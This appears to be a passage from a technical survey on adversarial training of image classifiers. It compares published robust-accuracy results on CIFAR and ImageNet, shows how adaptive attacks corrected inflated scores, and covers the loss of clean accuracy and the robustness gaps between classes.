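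Each epoch still contained 50,000 images, so it took no more computation than before. With the largest generated sets, 20% of the images in each epoch were real and 80% generated. When the set holds 50 million generated images, each appears only 1.6 times on average over 2,000 epochs, whereas each photograph appears 200 times in ordinary adversarial training for 200 epochs. Wang and colleagues report that robust overfitting disappeared, which let them train for much longer.

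This fits the argument that limited data causes part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because more images rule out more of the solutions that fit the training set but fail on new images, clean or attacked. The diffusion model was trained only on the original photographs, so the gain has to come from better use of them.

Wu and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of the effect. They trained the same vision transformer for 1,000 epochs with different shares of generated images and measured robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With only real images, the model reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy. With half the images generated, it reached 93.3% and 71.3%, and with 90% generated, 94.4% and 73.8%. Training on generated images alone was almost as good. The scores with only real images are probably lower than they could have been, because Wu and colleagues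 tested the final checkpoint instead of stopping early. Even so, early stopping gained Rice and colleagues only about eight points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the gain of about 17 points here.

The effect of the generated images' quality is less clear. Wang and colleagues compared their results with those of Rebuffi and colleagues, who had used an older diffusion model. With a million generated images each and the same WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.1% and robust accuracy from 60.7% to 63.4%, in half as many epochs. Wang and colleagues credit the newer model's more realistic images. But the older model could not generate a requested class, so a classifier had to guess the labels, and better labels may explain some of the improvement. Huang and colleagues suggest that generated images help partly because they are easier to classify than real ones.

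Wang and colleagues also trained one configuration five times to see how much the results vary by chance. The standard deviation was 0.15 points for clean accuracy and 0.12 for robust accuracy, so differences of one or two tenths of a point between published models could easily be due to chance.

### Larger networks and vision transformers

Larger networks helped little until there were enough images to train them. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues used no extra data and reached 56.8% robust accuracy with a 34-layer network and 57.1% with a slightly narrower 70-layer one. With a million generated images, Wang and colleagues gained 2.2 points by moving from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16. With 50 million, they gained 3.5 points, though the larger network also trained somewhat longer.

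Vision transformers depend even more on data. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches (2 × 2 pixels in ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2) and computes how much each patch should draw on every other one. Earlier vision transformers trained adversarially on small datasets performed worse than WideResNets, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With 50 million generated images, ViT-B/2 reached 94.4% clean and 71.3% robust accuracy, outperforming a WideResNet-70-16 with three times as many parameters. Training it for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised robust accuracy to 72.5%, and the larger ViT-L/2 reached 75.0% after 10,000 epochs.

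Wu and colleagues also replaced the usual optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. With the old optimiser, ViT-B/2 reached only 75.1% clean accuracy. A WideResNet gained about a tenth of a point from the switch, so the new optimiser alone does not explain the transformer's lead.

Their tests of β, the TRADES weight on stable predictions, are more surprising. In the original TRADES experiments, every increase in β lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy. But for ViT-B/2 with 50 million generated images, raising β from 2 to 6 lowered both clean accuracy, from 95.2% to 93.1%, and robust accuracy, from 71.2% to 70.7%. Robust accuracy was highest at β = 3, but only by a tenth of a point. A developer who kept the customary β of 5 or 6 would have lost clean accuracy without gaining robust accuracy.

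### Alignment with diffusion features

A diffusion model can also help a classifier through its internal activations, which encode what an image contains. Huang and colleagues call their method for using them diffusion representation alignment. During training, they add a little noise to the clean image, pass it through a frozen diffusion model and record the activations of a middle layer, d(x). The classifier receives the attacked image x′ and produces its own features, h(x′). A small extra network P translates these so that the two can be compared. The training loss becomes

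L = L_AT − λ · cos( P(h(x′)), d(x) )

where L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, cos is the cosine similarity and λ = 1.2. The second term rewards the classifier for extracting from an attacked image what the diffusion model extracts from the clean one. After training, the developer discards P and the diffusion model, so the finished classifier runs at its normal speed.

Without generated images, alignment raised a WideResNet-34-10 from the 84.6% clean and 55.3% robust accuracy of plain adversarial training to 89.2% and 57.7%. With 50 million generated images and ViT-B/2, it added 0.8 points of clean and 0.7 points of robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues' full method reached 95.13% clean and 72.03% robust accuracy, but most of the improvement over plain adversarial training came from the generated images, the change of network and ten times as many epochs, and little came from alignment.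 Wu and colleagues had already reached 95.2% clean accuracy on the same kind of network by lowering β to 2, so the gain in robust accuracy is more distinctive than the gain in clean accuracy.

Huang and colleagues tested whether aligning a classifier with any network trained on noisy images would work as well as aligning it with a diffusion model. They trained the diffusion model's encoder to classify noisy images instead of denoising them, then aligned a WideResNet-28-10 with it. Robust accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 64.1% for alignment with the diffusion model and 63.4% for no alignment. Learning to generate images therefore seems to produce features that learning to classify them does not. Used alone, however, those features gave limited protection: a simple classifier on top of the frozen diffusion model withstood small perturbations better than a standard network but was much less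 robust than an adversarially trained one.

### MeanSparse and the current record

The highest AutoAttack score on the leaderboard is 75.28%, with 93.60% clean accuracy. It comes from the 2024 WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, an operator added to a network after training. Without MeanSparse, the same network scores 73.71%. MeanSparse replaces activations close to their average with the average itself, on the theory that such small deviations contribute little to classification but account for much of an attack's effect.

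That gain disappeared under an adaptive attack. The operator is flat around the average, so gradients there give an attacker no information. When testers replaced its derivative with a smooth approximation, robust accuracy dropped to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. A second MeanSparse model likewise fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of the network it was built on. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy demonstrated, so the unmodified WideResNet-94-16 ranked first in April 2026. *VanillaBench* still listed MeanSparse as the most robust model in July 2026, at 75.28%.

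The correction was small compared with some others. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a method that combines a network's internal layers at several noisy resolutions. Its measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62% to 11%, because randomness and averaging had masked the gradients.

Wu and colleagues' 74.97% is lower than the original MeanSparse figure but higher than the corrected one. It appears to be the best published result that no stronger attack has reduced. RobustBench had not listed it by April 2026, so it has probably had less scrutiny than the results at the top of the leaderboard. But the model is an ordinary adversarially trained network with no added component that would interfere with gradients, and AutoAttack tests such models well.

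### A forecast from 2024

If more data and larger networks keep helping, one would like to know how far they can go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict this from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of seven different qualities. To measure the value of each additional image, they showed the network almost every image only once. They then fitted the loss on test images with a formula of this form:

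L = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains when both are infinite. B and E depend on image quality, and better images lower E. The formula predicted the losses well for two sets of generated images that Bartoldson and colleagues left out of the fit.

The fit implied that, with good images, N and D should grow at about the same rate. By that standard, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for their number of images. Using the same total computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. With more computation, they reached 73.71%, the 2024 entry in the table. That run processed 500 million images and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

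They also extrapolated from the formula, which predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time.

The figure of 10³⁰ is less certain than the practical advice. It is almost a billion times the computation used in the largest run, and it is very sensitive to the fitted value of E because human performance is so close to the predicted ceiling. If the true ceiling were a point or two lower, no amount of computation would be enough to match human performance; if it were a few points higher, the requirement could shrink by orders of magnitude. The formula also describes only one training method and one family of networks. It more firmly supports the conclusion that scaling up that method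 alone brings slow progress and requires large amounts of computation.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

The ceiling could be below 100% because the formula is flawed or because some attacked images are impossible to classify correctly. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. They also showed them to GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that can classify images.

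The three people were right about 64% of the time. If we assume they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46%, which is where the estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from. Bartoldson and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which counted an image as valid if two of the four participants gave the original label or one gave it with high confidence. By that test, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the full set.

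Many of the invalid images were merely unclear, but 39% of them, about 280, were what Bartoldson and colleagues call deceptive, meaning that most people made the same wrong choice as the model. For example, an attack might turn a blurry horse into something that looks like another animal. Such changes are most common in attacks on robust models, because fooling these models may require altering what the picture shows, while perturbations that look like faint noise are enough to fool a standard network.

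The study is small, and its 90% does not measure human robustness in the usual sense, because the attacks targeted the model and nobody searched for the perturbations that would best confuse a person. The participants also misclassified some of the clean versions, so part of the error comes from the difficulty of 32 × 32 pictures. The deceptive images still matter to the dispute over whether image classes are far enough apart. They show that a perturbation of 8/255 can be enough to make people assign a picture to a different class, even though the measured gaps between CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes seemed to leave plenty of room for it. The distance between sampled photographs therefore overstates the distance between the classes as people see them.

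100% is therefore the wrong target for robust accuracy at 8/255. A model that still labelled a picture "horse" after an attack had made it look like a deer would score higher on the benchmark but agree less with human judgement. Without the 727 invalid images, the 2024 model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimated human average rises to 96.5%. The model is closer to human performance than its benchmark score indicates, but the remaining 17-point gap consists of mistakes on images that people can still recognise.

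Robust accuracy depends as much on the perturbation budget as on the labels. Huang and colleagues' best model has a robust accuracy of 72.0% at 8/255 and 91.7% at 2/255, the latter 3.4 points below its clean accuracy. Current models would be nearly adequate for someone who expects very small perturbations. All these figures are averages over ten classes, and accuracy is much lower on some classes than on others.

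### Results since the forecast

In 2025 Wu and colleagues raised robust accuracy by 1.3 points over the 2024 record, after training for 10,000 epochs. Such a small gain from such a long run fits the prediction of slow progress. But they used a transformer instead of a WideResNet, and Bartoldson and colleagues had expected progress to come from new architectures and more efficient training. At equal training length, ViT-B/2 beat WideResNet-70-16 with little more than half the computation per image. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations assumes WideResNets, so it is probably too high for transformers, though nobody has fitted a comparable scaling law to them.

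Clean accuracy improved more over the same period, from 93.7% to 95.8%, while the best standard models reach about 99.5%. The predicted ceiling near 90% has not been tested, because the best robust accuracy is still 15 points below it.

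## The loss of clean accuracy across 186 models, and attempts to reduce it

The best recent robust model on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 95.8%, less than four points below the best standard models. Most robust models lose much more. The loss is easy to overlook because papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy without giving a standard model's accuracy on the same task. A reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% cannot tell whether adversarial training lowered it by two points or ten.

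*VanillaBench* makes this comparison for 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. For each model it computes

Δ = (clean accuracy of the robust model) − (clean accuracy of a standard model)

so a negative Δ is a loss. The models come from four tracks, each with its own dataset and perturbation budget. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In the table, "best" and "median" refer to standard models on the public Papers with Code leaderboards. "Same architecture" covers only the robust models for which *VanillaBench* found a standard accuracy for exactly the same network.

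| Track | Models | Mean clean | Mean robust | Δ to best | Δ to median | Δ to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

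### Which standard model to compare with

The average loss on ImageNet is 17.9 points measured against one reference and 8.5 against another. The best standard models tend to be large, recent networks trained on far more images than the benchmark contains. CoCa, for example, which holds the ImageNet record of 91.0%, was trained on a huge collection of images and text. Most robust models use older architectures and were trained on much less data. The gap to the best model therefore includes the effects of a better network and more data as well as the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

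A company that deploys an adversarially trained model instead of the best available classifier loses the full 17.9 points of clean accuracy. The 8.5-point figure is a better measure of what adversarial training does to a given network, but it is probably too low, because its ImageNet baselines come from the networks' original training recipes and later recipes give higher clean accuracy.

Differences in training data are harder to remove. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used additional data, and many of the strongest also trained on millions of generated images, while the matching standard networks mostly had only the original training set. If both had used the same data, the measured loss would probably be larger. *VanillaBench* also tries excluding standard models trained on extra data, but the best accuracy stays the same on every track. The filter relies on a leaderboard flag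 that is evidently unreliable, since CoCa passes despite its extra training data.

The median is a poor substitute because it depends on which models people submitted. The ImageNet leaderboard has 105 entries with accuracies from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest come from models given only one or a few examples of each class. Comparing each robust model with the best standard model of its year changes almost nothing, since the CIFAR records date from 2019 and 2020.

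Exact architecture matches exist for only 90 of the 186 models. For another 94, *VanillaBench* substitutes a related network. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where the average L∞ loss is 7.6 points with the substitutes and 7.9 without them. On CIFAR-100, however, the substitutes raise the loss from 14.0 to 17.5 points, apparently because of a mistake. The most robust CIFAR-100 model is a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed gap of −20.21. That implies a standard accuracy of 95.34%, which is the figure *VanillaBench* uses for the same network on CIFAR-10. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and with that baseline the gap would be less than six points. The exact matches are safer, even though there are only ten of them. (Some chart captions are wrong too. One puts every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, when the mean in the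 tables is 87.5%.)

### Why CIFAR-100 loses most

About half of the 29.5-point gap on CIFAR-100 comes from the strength of the best standard model rather than from adversarial training. That model scores 96.1%, about 15 points more than a standard WideResNet-28-10. On CIFAR-10, the same two kinds of model differ by only 3.5 points.

The loss on CIFAR-100 is still 14.0 points for matching architectures, compared with 7.9 on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* doesn't test why, but one likely reason is that CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. A shortage of data is one known cause of the trade-off. Many of the 100 classes also resemble each other. Five are kinds of tree, for example, and a small perturbation is more likely to make a model mistake an oak for a maple than a ship for a frog.

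The ranking also depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. Relative to a standard network's error rate, the loss is larger on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training roughly triples the error rate, from 4% to 12%. On CIFAR-100, the error rate rises from about 22% to 36%.

Across published models, higher robust accuracy is not associated with lower clean accuracy. The ten CIFAR-10 models most robust to L∞ attacks have clean accuracy that is on average 5.9 points below that of the best standard model, half the average gap for all models in the track. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. Larger networks and more data raise both accuracies, which can hide the trade-off that remains when network size and data are held fixed.

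### Training for several budgets at once

A developer can always recover clean accuracy by training on weaker attacks. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation budgets and tested every model with AutoAttack at 8/255. Halving the training budget from 8/255 to 4/255 raised clean accuracy from 84.1% to 88.5% and lowered robust accuracy from 31.3% to 26.8%. At a training budget of 1/255, clean accuracy was 93.1% and robust accuracy was 7.1%. These robust accuracies are low for ResNet-18, on which other researchers reach about 47%, but a remedy can still be judged by whether it achieves more than a smaller training budget would.

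Hou and Liu's own remedy is a single network that takes the expected budget ε as an extra input. A small auxiliary network turns ε into a scale Γ and a shift B for each channel of the activations F(x):

F(x) → (1 + Γ(ε)) · F(x) + B(ε)

The rest of the network is the same for every budget, so the addition increases the number of parameters by only 4.6%. During training, the program draws a random budget for the attack and also gives it to the network. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment with ResNet-18, the budget was zero with probability 3/7, and 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255 with probability 1/7 each.

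With ε set to zero, the network classifies 93.9% of clean images correctly. With ε set to 8/255, it classifies 45.2% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack of that size. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 gives 84.1% and 43.1%. Both of the network's scores are higher, but getting both requires knowing whether an attack is under way. If ε is set to zero and an attack of 8/255 arrives, accuracy falls to 11.7%. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the threat level must be known and leave attack detection to future work.

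A fairer comparison fixes the setting at 8/255 for all images. The network's clean accuracy is then 87.4%, and under PGD it still beats ordinary adversarial training on both clean and robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, however, its robust accuracy is 25.3%, against 31.3% for the ordinary network. The difference is larger on WideResNet-28-10, at 24.5% against 37.5%. Hou and Liu write that their network matches or surpasses the best specialised model at every budget under all three attacks they tried, but their AutoAttack results contradict this. Ordinary training at 4/255 gives 88.5% clean accuracy and 26.8% robust accuracy, both higher than the new network achieves at the fixed setting, so the method appears to offer no advantage over a smaller training budget.

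### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

Another approach keeps two networks, one accurate and one robust, and blends their answers. If g(x) and h(x) are the class probabilities from the standard and the robust network, the mixture is

(1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x)

with α between 0 and 1. Suppose that α is 0.6 and the input is a clean picture of a cat. The robust network wrongly favours "dog", with 0.45 against 0.35 for "cat", while the standard network gives "cat" 0.98 and "dog" 0.01. The mixture gives "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.27, which corrects the mistake. Now suppose that an attacker makes the standard network certain of "dog", while the robust network still gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.10. The mixture gives "cat" 0.51 and "dog" 0.46 and is still right.

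The mixture classifies an image correctly, whatever an attacker does to the standard network, as long as the robust network gives the correct class a margin of more than (1 − α)/α over every other class. In this example, that threshold is 0.67. The approach therefore works best if the robust network has high confidence when it is right under attack and low confidence when it is wrong on clean images.

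*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) uses a third network, trained on attacked examples, to choose α for each image. The experiments show that the mixture can withstand the kinds of attack used in that training, but not that it can withstand new ones. The third network also gives an attacker an additional target.

*MixedNUTS* (2024) needs no further training. It applies a nonlinear formula with three parameters to the robust network's output scores, aiming to widen the gap in confidence between correct and incorrect answers. A grid search finds the parameters and a single value of α. The formula hardly changes the robust network's accuracy when used alone, so the benefit comes from better confidence values.

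On CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing reaches 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy, and *MixedNUTS* reaches 95.19% and 69.71%. The WideResNet-70-16 of 2023, a strong single network, reaches 93.25% and 70.69%, so *MixedNUTS* has about two points more clean accuracy and one point less robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, *MixedNUTS* gains about eight points of clean accuracy and loses about three points of robust accuracy relative to the most robust model on the leaderboard (83.08% and 41.80%, against 75.13% and 44.78%). The tradeoff is worse on ImageNet, where it gains about 2.7 points of clean accuracy and loses about 3.6 points of robust accuracy relative to the most robust model (81.48% and 58.50%, against 78.80% and 62.12%).

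Mixing raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy, though on the CIFAR datasets it lowers it much less than a smaller training budget would. The robust scores come from AutoAttack. Much of the extra clean accuracy comes from the standard networks, which other developers had pretrained on large datasets, so mixing also benefits from data that most adversarially trained models were not trained on. It also requires running two networks, and the CIFAR-10 version of *MixedNUTS* has about 500 million parameters.

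### Changing the training loss

Other remedies keep one ordinary network and change only the training. The table compares three of them with plain adversarial training on ResNet-18, listing clean accuracy first and then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. ARAT comes from Waseda and colleagues, RPAT from Wang and Liu's *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), and Robust Alignment from the 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues. Each method's baseline results come from its own paper.

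| Method | CIFAR-10 baseline | CIFAR-10 with method | CIFAR-100 baseline | CIFAR-100 with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARAT | 83.8 / 42.4 | 87.8 / 49.0 | 55.8 / 19.5 | 67.5 / 23.4 |
| RPAT | 82.9 / 46.7 | 83.2 / 48.0 | 56.6 / 25.0 | 58.2 / 24.9 |
| Robust Alignment | 82.9 / 46.7 | 83.7 / 47.9 | 56.6 / 25.0 | 58.5 / 25.7 |

AutoAttack is an adequate test here, because all three methods produce an ordinary network.

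**ARAT.** Waseda and colleagues published asymmetric representation-regularized adversarial training in 2025. Like TRADES, it penalises a network for responding differently to a clean image x and its attacked version x′, but it compares internal features instead of predictions. The simplest loss of this kind is

α · L(f(x′), y) + β · L(f(x), y) + γ · dist(z, z′)

where z and z′ are the features of the clean and the attacked image, and α, β and γ are weights. Waseda and colleagues found that the last term often works against the other two. For more than 40% of the network's parameters, the gradient of the distance term pointed in the opposite direction to that of the classification terms.

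They traced the conflict to the two ways training can reduce the distance. It can move the attacked features towards the clean ones, as intended, or move the clean features towards the attacked ones, which damages information that the classifier needs. ARAT prevents this damage by treating z as a constant when it computes the gradient of the distance term. It also adds a small network that predicts the clean features from the attacked ones, which makes training steadier.

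ARAT also uses separate batch normalisation layers for clean and attacked images during training. These layers rescale activations by their average and spread over a batch of images. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, so a shared layer would use a mixture that suits neither. The finished model uses the attacked-image layers for every input, so it doesn't have to detect attacks.

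The separate normalisation seems to matter at least as much as the gradient conflict. The baseline had 82.9% clean and 46.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Treating z as a constant lowered these to 82.5% and 45.2%, while separate normalisation alone raised them to 84.4% and 48.0%. The two changes together gave 85.5% and 49.3%. When Waseda and colleagues switched a trained model to the clean-image normalisation layers, without changing any other weights, its clean accuracy rose from 87.9% to 92.8% and its accuracy under PGD fell from 52.1% to 2.0%.

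ARAT improves both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training, but the baseline in the table is weak. The baseline's robust accuracy is 42.4%, while the RPAT and Robust Alignment papers both report 46.7% for plain adversarial training of the same network. TRADES is a stronger baseline. On ResNet-18, ARAT's clean accuracy is 6.6 points higher than that of TRADES, and its robust accuracy is half a point higher. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, its clean accuracy is again 6.6 points higher, but its robust accuracy is a point lower. Averaging ARAT's weights over the course of training raises its robust accuracy to 2.3 points above that of TRADES, but the TRADES weights were not averaged.

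The clean-accuracy gain is most striking on CIFAR-100, where ARAT reaches 67.5% clean accuracy and TRADES 54.7%, with almost the same robust accuracy. An earlier method, LBGAT, had already achieved most of this gain, with 65.9% clean and 23.2% robust accuracy. It trains the robust network to match a standard network's predictions on clean images.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, address a similar conflict by changing the weight update directly. When the gradients of the clean and attacked losses point in sufficiently different directions, the method turns the update towards the clean gradient. For a ResNet-18, they report that clean accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.6%, and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 47.0% to 74.4%. The robust figure is hard to believe because the model still scored 70.3% at 32/255, an eighth of the full brightness range. Even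 their plain adversarially trained model scored 38.8% at that budget. An effective attack should do far more damage at four times the usual budget, so this version of PGD was probably too weak.

**RPAT.** Wang and Liu began by measuring how much an attack changes the output scores of a network trained with ordinary adversarial training. Oddly, the average change was smaller on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. They conclude that training has already made the network too insensitive to perturbations of the vulnerable images, and that the decision boundary is too close to them. Another explanation is that an image near the boundary needs only a small change in scores to be misclassified, so such images would be common among the successful attacks however well the network had learned them.

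Their remedy encourages the output scores z to change at a steady rate between the clean and the attacked image. With x̃ as the midpoint between x and x′, the extra term in the loss penalises any difference between

z(x̃) − z(x) and z(x′) − z(x̃)

For example, if the score for "cat" is 8 on the clean picture and 4 on the attacked one, it should be about 6 at the midpoint.

The gains are small and not entirely consistent. On CIFAR-10, adding the term to plain adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points and robust accuracy by 1.3. Adding it to TRADES slightly lowered robust accuracy, and adding it to MART, a relative of TRADES, lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the term improved both accuracies for all four training methods Wang and Liu tried.

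**Robust Alignment** combines the weaker perturbations for images near the decision boundary with a similar requirement that the network's predictions change steadily as the image changes. It makes two variants of a training image, for instance by cropping it differently, attacks both, and blends the attacked images. The network's prediction for the blend should equal its predictions for the two clean variants, blended in the same proportions.

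Robust Alignment improves clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.8 points and robust accuracy by 1.2. However, consistency training, an earlier method that trains the model to make similar predictions on two attacked variants of an image, reaches 83.4% and 47.7%. Robust Alignment is ahead of it by less than 0.3 points on each measure, about the same as the variation between training runs. On another small network, Robust Alignment has 82.8% clean and 51.7% robust accuracy, and the paper lists RPAT at 82.3% and 50.8%. Wang and Liu had reported 82.6% and 51.0% for RPAT on that network, which would reduce the lead to 0.2 and 0.7 points. Training on generated images has raised both accuracies by far more than either method.

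### Dummy classes for hard attacked images

The largest reported improvement came from relaxing the requirement that a clean image and its attacked version belong to the same class. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that four adversarial training methods tend to fail on the same CIFAR-10 images, and up to 40% of attacked images were misclassified by all four. Wang, Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the usual training goal is too strict. It could equally mean that some images are difficult for any method, especially as some attacked images no longer look like their original class even to people.

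Their method adds one dummy class for every real one, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. The training label for a clean picture of a cat puts most of its weight on "cat" and the rest on "dummy cat". For an attacked picture, most of the weight goes to "dummy cat". After training, if the network's highest output is a dummy class, a step outside the network converts it to the corresponding real class, so "dummy cat" counts as a correct answer for a cat.

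Dividing the weight between the two labels was important. When Wang and colleagues put all the weight for clean images on the real class and all the weight for attacked images on the dummy class, the network did very well under the PGD attack used in training but collapsed under AutoAttack, because it had learned to recognise PGD in particular. With divided labels, adding the method to plain adversarial training of ResNet-18 raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.9% to 88.8% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 58.6%. When added to TRADES, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.6.

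The 12-point gain in robust accuracy should have raised suspicion, because it came from a change of labels, with no extra data or larger network. AutoAttack is designed for ordinary classifiers, but this one depends on a conversion step that the network's outputs don't reflect. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with an adaptive attack and reduced robust accuracy to 29.5% on CIFAR-10 and 10.6% on CIFAR-100, far below plain adversarial training on both datasets.

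The clean accuracy of 88.8% is real, but robust accuracy falls by 17 points instead of rising by 12. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 had almost the same clean accuracy, 88.5%, and a robust accuracy of 26.8% after ordinary adversarial training at 4/255. Hou and Liu trained their model less effectively than Wang and colleagues did, so a well-trained model at 4/255 would probably do better than the dummy classes.

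## Differences between classes that the average hides

Clean and robust accuracy are averages over all the classes in a dataset, and after adversarial training they can hide large differences between classes. Under attack, a typical adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies about two-thirds of car images but only about a fifth of cat images, even though it trained on 5,000 images of each. The average therefore overstates the protection against an attacker who can target the weakest classes.

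Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured class-wise accuracy, meaning clean or robust accuracy computed separately for each class. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, once with standard training and once with PGD training at 8/255. The table shows the two classes with the fewest errors under standard training and the two with the most. Robust accuracy is measured against PGD.

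| Class | Clean, standard training | Clean, PGD training | Robust, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| All ten classes | about 93% | 84.5% | 43.6% |

On clean images, PGD training widened the accuracy gap between cars and cats from 9.5 percentage points to 28.7. Under attack, the PGD-trained model's gap was 48.4 points. The standard model's robust accuracy was zero for every class, so it had no gap under attack.

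Clean accuracy fell by 23.5 points for cats and only 4.3 for cars, but the error rate roughly tripled for both, from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats and from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars. The gap between the classes might therefore have widened only because the model makes three times as many mistakes on everything. Xu and colleagues raised this possibility and built a theoretical model to test it.

*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) gives robust accuracies under PGD for all ten classes. The last column below, from *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026), is for a stronger model that Rebuffi and colleagues trained with extra data.

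| Class | PGD training, robust accuracy | TRADES, robust accuracy | Stronger model, GF-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 71.6% | 80.6% | 0.616 |
| Truck | 66.8% | 65.6% | 0.582 |
| Airplane | 63.8% | 67.8% | 0.528 |
| Ship | 63.1% | 71.8% | 0.553 |
| Horse | 59.5% | 66.9% | 0.562 |
| Frog | 57.4% | 59.3% | 0.441 |
| Bird | 39.1% | 37.8% | 0.373 |
| Dog | 38.6% | 43.9% | 0.368 |
| Deer | 36.7% | 40.6% | 0.341 |
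| Cat | 25.3% | 29.4% | 0.283 |
| All ten classes | 52.1% | 56.3% | 0.465 |

For each image, the GF-Score takes the model's confidence in the correct class minus its confidence in the strongest wrong class, replaces negative values with zero, and multiplies by √(π/2), or about 1.25. The result is meant as a lower bound on the L2 change an attacker would need to make the model misclassify the image, and it can be computed without running an attack. The table shows the average score for each class.

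The five weakest classes are in the same order for PGD training and for the stronger model, although the measures and training methods differ. Shah and colleagues scored 17 robust CIFAR-10 models, and the lowest score was for cats in 13 of them and for dogs in the other four. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which robust accuracy was 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats.

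Other datasets have similar gaps. Tian and colleagues found differences of 40 to 50 points between the best and worst classes on CIFAR-100, on SVHN's house numbers and on STL-10, a dataset much like CIFAR-10. Among 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, the gap reached 80 points. Even on MNIST, where overall robust accuracy exceeded 95%, the gap was 6 points. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that adversarial training on ImageNet widened the existing differences in clean accuracy between classes.

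### Why cats are weaker than cars

Attacks usually make a model mistake an image for one from a similar class. Tian and colleagues recorded these mistakes in confusion matrices, which have a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. On CIFAR-10, models mostly confused animals with other animals, such as cats with dogs, and vehicles with other vehicles. Several of the ten classes are similar to cats, but only trucks are similar to cars. On STL-10, models almost never mistook a dog for a truck, and on SVHN they often confused the digits 6 and 8.

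The differences between classes seem to come mainly from the data. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that different architectures had nearly the same strong and weak classes, and that changing the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule hardly affected the pattern. The differences also appeared both in networks trained on images with mainly robust features and in networks trained on images with mainly non-robust ones, so non-robust features alone cannot explain why cats do badly.

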